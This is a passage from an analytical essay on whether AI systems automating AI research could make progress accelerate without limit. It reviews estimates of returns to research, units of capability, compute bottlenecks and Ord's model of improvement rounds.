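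They expect this to produce growth spurts, which can come from low ceilings on improvement as well as from bottlenecks. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already uses 50 per cent of their capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency.

A spurt could still have lasting effects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system used to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. But a spurt in easily checked work is weak evidence that progress in other work will follow.

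### A quantity without natural units

Efficiency has an obvious unit, since twice as efficient means half the computing power for the same result. Nothing comparable exists for capability. The benchmark index that Cunningham and colleagues use, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows why. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a system with capability C gets a score of

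S(a · (C − D))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where a is a constant for that benchmark and S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Adding 100 to every C and D leaves each predicted score unchanged. So does multiplying every C and D by ten and dividing every a by ten. The data determine the order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but Ho and colleagues have to choose the zero and the unit.

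Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Measured by C, the best models have improved by a steady 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues find that the time horizon is close to an exponential function of C, so the same progress multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 a year. Ord points out the same ambiguity in chess. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength, where a player twice as strong has two-to-one odds of winning. The programs' strength has therefore grown exponentially.

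An elasticity therefore means little until someone fixes the scale. One more point is a gain of 0.7 per cent for a system that scores 150, but if the zero had been 100 points higher, the same system would score 50 and the point would be a gain of 2 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues take the exponential of the index as C, so the elasticity no longer depends on where the zero is, but it still depends on the size of the unit. They estimate that 1 per cent more computing power in training raises this C by 6.5 per cent, and they assume that 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency does the same. If Epoch AI had made its units ten times larger, the estimate would be 0.65 per cent.

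The strength of the whole loop doesn't depend on the units chosen for C. With larger units, each per cent gain in efficiency produces a tenth as large a percentage gain in C, but each per cent gain in C speeds up research ten times as much. The product is the same, so researchers can estimate whether the loop sustains itself without settling the natural scale of intelligence.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gets a similar result in a different way. He measures capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, and calls this a local coordinate, not a universal scale. A small increase in capability raises research productivity because better AI helps with the research, but also lowers it because the next step is harder. Burtsev divides the gain by the loss. If this ratio is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones. The units cancel,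 and in the R = T · A model the ratio is λ/β.

In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing this ratio. The speed of progress alone therefore doesn't show whether improvements are feeding on themselves. But his measure can't register a wholly new ability, because a task nobody could do at the starting date has no initial cost to compare with later ones.

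Some conclusions about C itself also survive a change of scale. If a measure reaches infinity at some date, its logarithm does too, so Ord finds that the test for a singularity gives the same answer for both, but the test for superexponential growth does not. A singularity in a narrow measure can be harmless. For example, the average time between a machine's failures goes to infinity as its reliability approaches 100 per cent. An infinite time horizon would likewise mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task that METR tests, but the system might still lack creativity or learn slowly.

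### How many copies a smarter model is worth

Cunningham and colleagues also propose a formula that includes both the number of AI researchers and their quality. If K is the computing power that runs them, the effective AI workforce is

C^γ · K

With C as the exponential of the index, they put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3. Raising the index by one point then has the same effect as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. By this formula, the older model would need 11 to 120 times as much computing power to do as much research as the newer one.

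The effect on total research effort is smaller, because running AI is only part of the cost of research. If running AI took up 10 per cent of a company's research budget, an extra index point would raise total research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent. The companies don't publish the actual share.

The range for γ comes from dividing one estimate by another. Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) estimates that, on most language tasks, developers could train a model with a tenth of the computing power and make up for it by using 10 to 100 times as much on each answer. That increase is one to two powers of ten, and dividing 1 and 2 by 6.5 gives roughly 0.15 and 0.3.

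Multiplying by 6.5 again removes the index. Doubling the efficiency of training has the same effect as running two to four times as many copies, while doubling the efficiency of running AI allows exactly twice as many. If that is right, putting resources into smarter models is at least as good as putting them into more copies, which supports Ord's lower bound.

But the same study gives less favourable figures for the other direction, where cutting the compute needed to run a model to about a tenth took 10 to 100 times as much training. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of training allows only 1.4 to 2 times as many copies to run, and γ is about 0.08 to 0.15. The evidence doesn't settle whether smarter AI researchers or more of them would speed up research more.

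Cunningham and colleagues also note that the two estimates behind γ come from different tasks and different generations of AI. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* includes a newer check that uses graduate-level science questions. A model with a tenth of the training needed about 14 times as many tokens (the units in which a model reads and writes text) to get the same score. That roughly fits the older range, although a smaller model usually needs less computing power per token.

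The trade-off also varies by task. It works best where a computer can easily check many attempts, as with code that has to pass a test. Epoch AI doesn't expect it to work for tasks that need specific facts. According to Epoch AI's *Train Once Deploy Many AI and Increasing Returns*, the trade-off usually holds only across a few powers of ten. The formula has no such limit, so it implies that enough copies of any weak model equal the best one. Tadepalli set out to remove this same assumption about novices.

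### What a model of intelligence needs

Yudkowsky wanted a model that treats the number, speed, size and quality of minds separately. Recent work does some of this and identifies other things a model should include. One is computing power for experiments, since even brilliant researchers have to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate how easily thinking can replace computing power, and their two methods give very different answers. Another is Ord's generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes.

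No existing model includes every item in the table. The most serious omission is ability beyond that of the best human researchers, because Good's argument starts from a machine that already has it.

| What a model needs | Where it exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate terms for the number and quality of AI researchers | Tadepalli; Cunningham and colleagues | Separate terms for speed and size |
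| A limit on how far copies can replace quality | Tadepalli, for tasks that AI can't yet do | A limit within each task |
| Ability beyond the best human researchers | Cunningham and colleagues, but only as a larger effective workforce | Better judgement about what to research |
| Different kinds of capability | Cunningham and colleagues | A link between narrow capability and growth spurts |
| Results that don't depend on the units of capability | Cunningham and colleagues; Burtsev; Ord, for singularities | A measure that covers work nobody can easily score |
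| Computing power for experiments | Whitfill and Wu; Cunningham and colleagues | An agreed estimate of how far thinking can replace it |
| The time each round takes | Ord; Burtsev | A link to which tasks AI can do |
| An explanation of which tasks AI learns next | Tadepalli, by task length | Companies' choices about what to automate |

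## Do returns to AI research fall too fast?

Better AI researchers can keep speeding up progress only if their improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The return to research is λ/β, where λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If research is fully automated and the stock of computers is fixed, progress accelerates only if λ/β is above 1.

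### Estimating the return from past research

The usual method rearranges Jones's formula for steady growth:

(growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R) = λ/β

If research effort doubles every year, the return is 1 when efficiency also doubles every year and 0.5 when efficiency takes two years to double.

This method works only when growth is steady. After a sudden rise in research effort, technology takes time to catch up, and until then the ratio comes out too low. The method also can't separate λ from β. A return of 1.25 could mean that λ is 1 and β is 0.8, or that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4. If efficiency starts out growing at 50 per cent a year, the first pair leads to a singularity in 10 years and the second in 20.

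The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divided research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, and set λ at 1. They calculated research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by this number. In the ideas production function, research productivity equals A^(−β), so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows.

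In the American economy since the 1930s, research productivity fell about three times as fast as technology grew. That gives a β of 3.1 and a return of about 0.32.

Computer chips give a very different estimate. Between 1971 and 2014, chips improved roughly three-million-fold, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. By the end, each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Since 18 is about three million to the power of 0.2, β is 0.2 and the return is 5. This return may be too high, because chip-makers also benefited from research in physics, chemistry and software by people who aren't included in the count of researchers.

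### Estimates for software

AI software could resemble either case. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the returns to research on several kinds of software. Their estimate was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which is unusually well documented because its developers keep public records of the changes they test. For other software, such as image recognition and programs that solve logic problems, their estimates ranged from roughly 1 to 3.5. The margins of error were wide.

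Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects estimates of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient:

| What became more efficient | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
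| Training systems to play the video game Dota | 25 days |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 10 to 18 months |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (range 5 to 14) |
| Running language models, by cost, since late 2021 | 3.6 months |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models and settle on a doubling time of about six months. They consider the eight-month estimate too slow because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and fine-tuning. They consider the 3.6-month estimate too fast because it includes cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

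Calculating the return also requires the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. If effort triples every year, it doubles every 7.6 months, and a six-month doubling time for efficiency implies a return of about 1.3. The range for training language models implies returns from 0.5 to 1.5, and the running-cost figure implies 2.1.

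Eth and Davidson conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies a return above 1. In a later paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used 1.2 as their central estimate, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would slow down quickly near the bottom of that range and explode near the top.

Better data might move the estimate in either direction. Staff counts treat a new graduate and an experienced researcher as equal, and include people who do no research. Efficiency figures leave out abilities that no earlier system had, which Forethought thinks may matter more than efficiency. Both problems could make the true return higher than the estimate. But researchers have also had increasing computing power for experiments, and if some of the progress came from that, estimates based on staff numbers alone are too high.

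### A test with three parts

A return above 1 is enough only if AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, more efficient AI adds less than proportionally to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three parts:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

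Both effects are elasticities. Their product is the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. If the return is 1, their product must exceed 1 for the extra effort to outweigh the extra difficulty.

For the return to research, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so that

ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The calculation treats the growth of research effort as the average growth of staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AIs that do research, weighted by spending on each. Staff and experimental computing power have each roughly tripled every year. Companies don't publish how much they spend on running these AIs, so the calculation assumes this spending is still too small to matter.

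This assumption may already be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If 10 per cent of research spending went to running AI researchers, and that part grew tenfold a year, total research effort would grow about 3.4-fold a year and the return would drop to 0.9.

The estimate of how efficiency affects capability uses a slope of 6.5 from Epoch AI's index, which means that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. It assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps exactly as much as an equal increase in compute. This may be wrong, because some algorithmic improvements seem to help large training runs much more than small ones.

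No good estimate exists for the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

This is the source of their threshold of 15 per cent per index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

The 15 per cent figure depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling every year, the test becomes:

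| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (the largest training runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calculation) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all software improvements) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all software improvements, newer estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

### From a fourfold speedup to 9 per cent

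To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with its coding agent. They assume that AI was not yet speeding up engineers at that time. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff put their speedup from Claude at about fourfold. Over the 16 index points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, that makes the gain per point

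4^(1/16) = 1.09

or about 9 per cent. The strength of the loop is then ln 4/16 × 6.5, or about 0.56, where 1 would be enough. Put another way, 16 points are worth about as much as 12 times more training compute. To pass the test, AI would have had to make research 12 times more productive over those 16 points.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high for this period. The survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8, so the calculation combines two models. Ryan Greenblatt also doubts the survey result in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He takes a true fourfold speedup to mean that Anthropic would give up AI in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, meetings included. He thinks it very unlikely that Claude helped that much.

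The amount of code gives another estimate. Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a personal note that some of his colleagues disagree with, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that this implies a speedup of more than twofold. For example, if coding used to take half of researchers' time and σ is 1, eight times as much code makes them 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 7 per cent a point. But the extra code may be worth less than the code people wrote before. One commenter on the note said AI had let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

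Speeding up people's work also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labour. If labour has an exponent of 0.55 in research effort, as in one of Greenblatt's models, a fourfold speedup raises total effort about 2.1-fold. The gain per point then falls to about 5 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is nevertheless rising. Moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did almost nothing for AI researchers, while moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them considerably. The gain from each of the latest few points could therefore be much larger than the average over all 16. OpenAI's growing use of AI for its own coding also suggests the company finds AI increasingly valuable.

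### Has AI research already sped up?

AI progress can speed up without AI causing it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. AI could not yet do much research then. The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of that earlier period came after the jump that Epoch AI found, so reasoning models can't easily explain this second acceleration.

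The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

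METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at 80 per cent.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, doubling labour alone multiplies algorithmic progress by only the square root of 2, so researchers would have to become 4 to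 9 times as productive to speed it up 2 to 3 times.

Cotra then adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find and estimates about tenfold, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold from internal models. Self-reports have been unreliable, but these roughly agree with an estimate based on measured progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this overstates AI's contribution. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has reason to buy more computing power for experiments. This experimental compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for it reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 per cent to less than half. The extra computing power may be an indirect result of better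 AI, but it still has to come from outside the research loop.

The pace of progress can double without meeting the test for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose algorithms improvement and research effort both tripled every year. At twice that pace of improvement, ideas would also get harder to find twice as fast, so effort would have to grow ninefold a year. If staff and experimental computing power still only tripled, AI would have to supply another tripling every year just to maintain the new pace.

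A rise in reported speedups from fourfold in April to twelvefold in the autumn would be more than enough for that. Whether it would pass the test depends on how many index points the models gained over the same period. With a return of 1, a threefold increase in research productivity passes if the models gained no more than about seven points.

The actual gain was probably larger. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that the Claude Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140 on Anthropic's own version of the index between June 2024 and February 2025. At twice that pace, models would gain about 15 points in half a year. A threefold increase spread over those 15 points would be less than 8 per cent a point, about half of what the test requires. This is a rough calculation from informal reports, and Anthropic's index may not use the same units as Epoch AI's. But it shows how AI could greatly speed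 up research while progress still depended on growing staff and computing power.

Newer information could also change estimates of the return to research. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in capability. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have usually been too high. Economists attribute to algorithms the gains that computing power doesn't explain. If models used less computing power than economists thought, algorithms probably improved faster, which would raise the estimated return and lower the 15 per cent threshold.

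Kaplan also shows that estimates of progress depend heavily on the measure used. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further to reason and follow instructions. It was almost the same for the three Sonnet models that scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Their software therefore hardly improved when measured by loss, but when measured by the index, using the slope of 6.5, it improved almost as much as if Anthropic had used five times the training compute.

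### Two sceptical arguments

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that research productivity usually falls as people use up the easiest ideas. Researchers in many fields need more and more effort to keep improving at the same rate, and he sees no good reason to expect AI research to be an exception. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest improvements in what computers can do, as in chess.

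But falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion. Thorstad's evidence shows that β is above zero, but an explosion in the R = T · A model requires only that β be below λ, as it seems to be for chips.

The point about chess is a good reason to doubt that a larger machine will be much smarter. It matters less for a labour explosion, which needs only more AI researchers. Thorstad also argues that such a dramatic claim needs strong evidence, and he seems right. Estimates of the return fall on both sides of 1, so they don't provide that evidence, but they don't show that progress will fizzle out either.

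In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also argues that the present pace already requires exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate a gap of only about twofold, and most of the difference could come from the assumed speedup. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Over 16 points, that would be a gain of 2 to 4 per cent per point, so the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

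Naam wrote in September 2026 that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's findings five weeks later weaken this part of his case, though a doubled pace is still far from runaway growth. They don't contradict his claim about resources, because Anthropic's staff and computing power kept growing.

A better reply is that the loop should strengthen as AI takes over more research. At present, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises research effort by perhaps 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, because people still do much of the work. In the R = T · A model, where AI does all the research, the same gain raises research effort by 1 per cent. The gap that Naam estimates could therefore close without any change in β. Whether it would close completely depends partly on how well AI researchers can make up for limited computing power.

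### When the researchers change

All estimates of the return to AI research come from a period when people did most of the research and companies expanded it mainly by hiring. Hiring has a low λ if new employees duplicate one another's work or spend much of their time in meetings. Cotra stresses that a tenfold speedup from AI is more like giving each researcher ten times as many hours in the day than like hiring nine more people for each one. If Yudkowsky is right that speed matters more than numbers, λ may be higher for faster researchers than for extra ones.

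This could reverse the conclusion. If λ was 0.4 for hiring and β was 0.5, the return estimated from past data would be 0.8, and progress would seem unable to sustain itself. If λ were 0.8 for faster researchers, the return would be 1.6, even though ideas got harder to find at the same rate.

β might change too, in the other direction. AI can try thousands of small adjustments that no person would have had the patience for. If this led only to a growth spurt, an estimate from the first few months would be too optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that people have widely noticed AI's unaided work on optimising algorithms running into diminishing returns. Research on new ways for AI to learn might not follow the same pattern, but there is much less data on it.

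New data won't solve the problem immediately, because the simple formula for the return only works when growth is steady. If AI is speeding up its own development, growth isn't steady, and efficiency may not yet reflect the latest rise in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the return under these conditions as future work.

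## Do computing power and training time limit the acceleration?

Extra AI researchers speed up progress only if they can test their ideas. Testing whether a new training method works requires training a model with it, which takes computing power and time. Better thinking can reduce the need for tests, but nobody knows by how much.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The R = T · A model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu add the computing power for experiments, E, and combine it with research labour, L, which includes both people and AI:

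R = [a · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here a is the weight of experiments in research effort, and σ measures how easily labour can replace them. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases but computing power for experiments stays fixed. It assumes that a is 0.5 and that E and L start equal.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
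| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 330 |

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does while the stock of computers stays fixed. If σ is above 1, growth explodes under the usual condition, λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is (1−a) · λ > β, so if a is 0.5, the return to research must be above 2. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can explode only if β is negative. They find that implausible, because a fixed team of people could then produce an explosion without AI.

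The ceiling on research effort could still be high. With σ at 0.5, it is 1/a times the starting effort, where a is the weight on experiments, so effort could rise tenfold if that weight were only 0.1.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from companies' spending. If computing power gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more of it per employee. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They give a σ of 2.58, which would mean that thinking could easily replace computing power.

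But researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's best models, and those models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimate σ using the number of large experiments a company can run, which they measure by dividing its research computing power by the amount it uses for training. This gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can replace a large experiment.

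Both estimates reflect the same shift in companies' spending over the decade, from staff towards computing. The shift looks like a switch to a cheaper input if computing is priced per unit, because that price fell. But large experiments became more expensive, since models grew faster than prices fell, so the shift also looks like companies paying more for something they couldn't do without.

One statistical argument favours the version with large experiments. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, the data for this version are worse, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always a third of what companies use for training, so the number of large experiments never changes in their data.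 They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90 per cent of its computing power for research and development going to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does not distort the estimate of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. For now, σ could be above or below 1.

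Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could settle the question by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but they note that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The survey probably wouldn't be precise enough. In the table, doubling labour raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.5 if σ is 2.58, and managers can't guess accurately enough to distinguish the two. With 1,000 times the labour, the factors are 2 and 330. Only AI labour can vary that much, so the experiment with AI looks most useful.

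METR has run a test that comes fairly close to measuring whether computing power limits AI research. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. But METR counted the cost of the agents' thinking and the cost of their experiments together, so the result doesn't show which one limited progress.

AI researchers may be able to manage with less computing power. Forethought points out that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. AI could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop the experiment as soon as the result is clear. Even so, Forethought lowers its best guess for the return to research from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when computing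 power is fixed.

If σ is below 1, savings of this kind raise the ceiling but don't remove it. To remove it, AI would have to learn from smaller and smaller experiments as it improved. In the version with large experiments, better algorithms don't help by themselves, because they also improve the company's best model, and an experiment at that model's scale still uses as much computing power as before.

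### Algorithms that need large computers

Computing power may also determine how much a new algorithm improves efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of these gains by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more computing power it then needed to perform as well. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers couldn't test still left the total gain below a factor of 100.

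They then trained models of different sizes. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. They project a gain of about 350-fold from the Transformer at the scale of 2023 models. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain. With the smaller improvements, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two large changes make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

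That projection extends far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Better settings for the older design might also have narrowed the gap. The direction of the result seems more reliable than the figure of 350.

Measured progress in algorithms can therefore continue without new ideas. Suppose a company trains the same kind of model every year with more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithms appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with the older design, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

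Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study to show that efficiency doubles about every 7 months when computing power grows, but about every 13 months when training runs are fixed at 10^18 operations. If research effort triples every year, those doubling times imply returns to research of about 1.1 and 0.6, which are on opposite sides of the boundary. Most of the progress at fixed size came from one change, the switch to Transformers.

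The study covers only the main phase of training, leaving out reasoning, later training and more efficient ways to run a finished model. The number of AI researchers depends directly on how efficiently finished models run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most software progress may come from better data and that some estimates could be wrong by almost a factor of ten. Data could then become a limit too, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that a shortage would slow an explosion without stopping it.

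Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two equations for capability. The usual one is C = A · T, in which better algorithms always help. The alternative is

C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Let T be 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing. If the company then doubles its computing power, C rises fourfold, because it can finally use algorithms it already has. AI researchers on a fixed stock of computers would soon reach the point where better algorithms stopped helping.

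Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers every year. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more computing power than anyone owned, and no way to test them. If computing power stopped growing, AI researchers could look for algorithms that made better use of small training runs, as many university researchers already do.

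That seems plausible, but past data can't confirm it. University researchers worked with small budgets throughout the period, yet the gains at small scale came to less than 100-fold, which is somewhat weak evidence against the reply. But Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested methods that became standard in large models, so they may have missed some that only help small ones.

Dependence on scale can even make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests that each increase in computing power makes new algorithms worth finding. An explosion that began with far larger computers than today's might therefore start with many useful, unexplored ideas.

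### When each round takes time

In equations for dA/dt, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to build an improvement into a working system before that system can help find the next improvement. Ord therefore models progress as a series of rounds, each with its own generation time.

Suppose every round takes six months, and the first round doubles capability, the next multiplies it by 4, the next by 8, and so on. After six rounds, or three years, capability has risen by a factor of 2^21, or about two million. Growth is superexponential, but capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

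Now suppose the rounds take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. As with Moravec's shrinking intervals, infinitely many rounds then fit into one year. Capability becomes infinite by the end of that year, even if each round adds the same one unit.

Ord's condition for a singularity has two parts. Let τₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. A singularity occurs exactly when

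τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + … is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Larger improvements can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. If round n takes 6/n months, the rounds keep getting shorter, but their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity. If round n takes 6/n^1.01 months, all the rounds together take about 50 years, and a singularity is possible. The tenth round would differ between the two cases by less than half a day, so nobody could tell from a few rounds of real AI development which case applied.

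A singularity also needn't bring faster progress at first. In the example where the rounds keep halving, the twentieth lasts about 30 seconds, and capability has risen by only 20 units by its end. If rounds stopped getting shorter then, or much earlier, the singularity would never happen. The example with fixed rounds reaches its two-million-fold rise without such short rounds.

### Acceleration without a singularity

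Growth can also accelerate forever without a singularity in a continuous model, as it does in Kurzweil's. Ord's example, which closely resembles one of Moravec's equations, is

dA/dt = A · log A

Let B stand for log A. Its rate of change is (dA/dt)/A, which equals log A, so dB/dt = B. Therefore B grows exponentially, and A follows a double exponential.

This form could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from one another. Ord thinks this is plausible, but that the form could easily fail to hold if researchers duplicate work or ideas get harder to find.

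Most models of automated research, including R = T · A, instead use power laws, in which dA/dt is proportional to A raised to some exponent. Any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity. These models can't produce growth that keeps accelerating but stays finite, so their conclusions come partly from the choice of equation. The table compares an exponent of 1.1 with Ord's example, starting both at A = 2.7.

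| Year | A · log A | A^1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 33 |
| 3 | 530 million | 150 |
| 9 | a number with about 3,500 digits | about 10^23 |
| After about 9.05 years | finite | infinite |

The curve without a singularity is far ahead for almost the whole period, and the curve with one overtakes it only in the last instant. For anyone living through the first three years, how fast A was growing would matter much more than whether the equation had a singularity.

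Ord's result weakens the inference that monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent must be heading for a singularity. It doesn't show that an explosion would be slow or safe. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year.

### How short a round can get

Generation times vary widely among the ways AI could improve AI. Ord's examples range from decades for new chip-printing technology, through months for a better main training phase, to seconds for changes to the scaffold, the software that guides how a model approaches a task and uses its tools. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An AI could rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but without changes to the model, it would probably soon run out of useful improvements.

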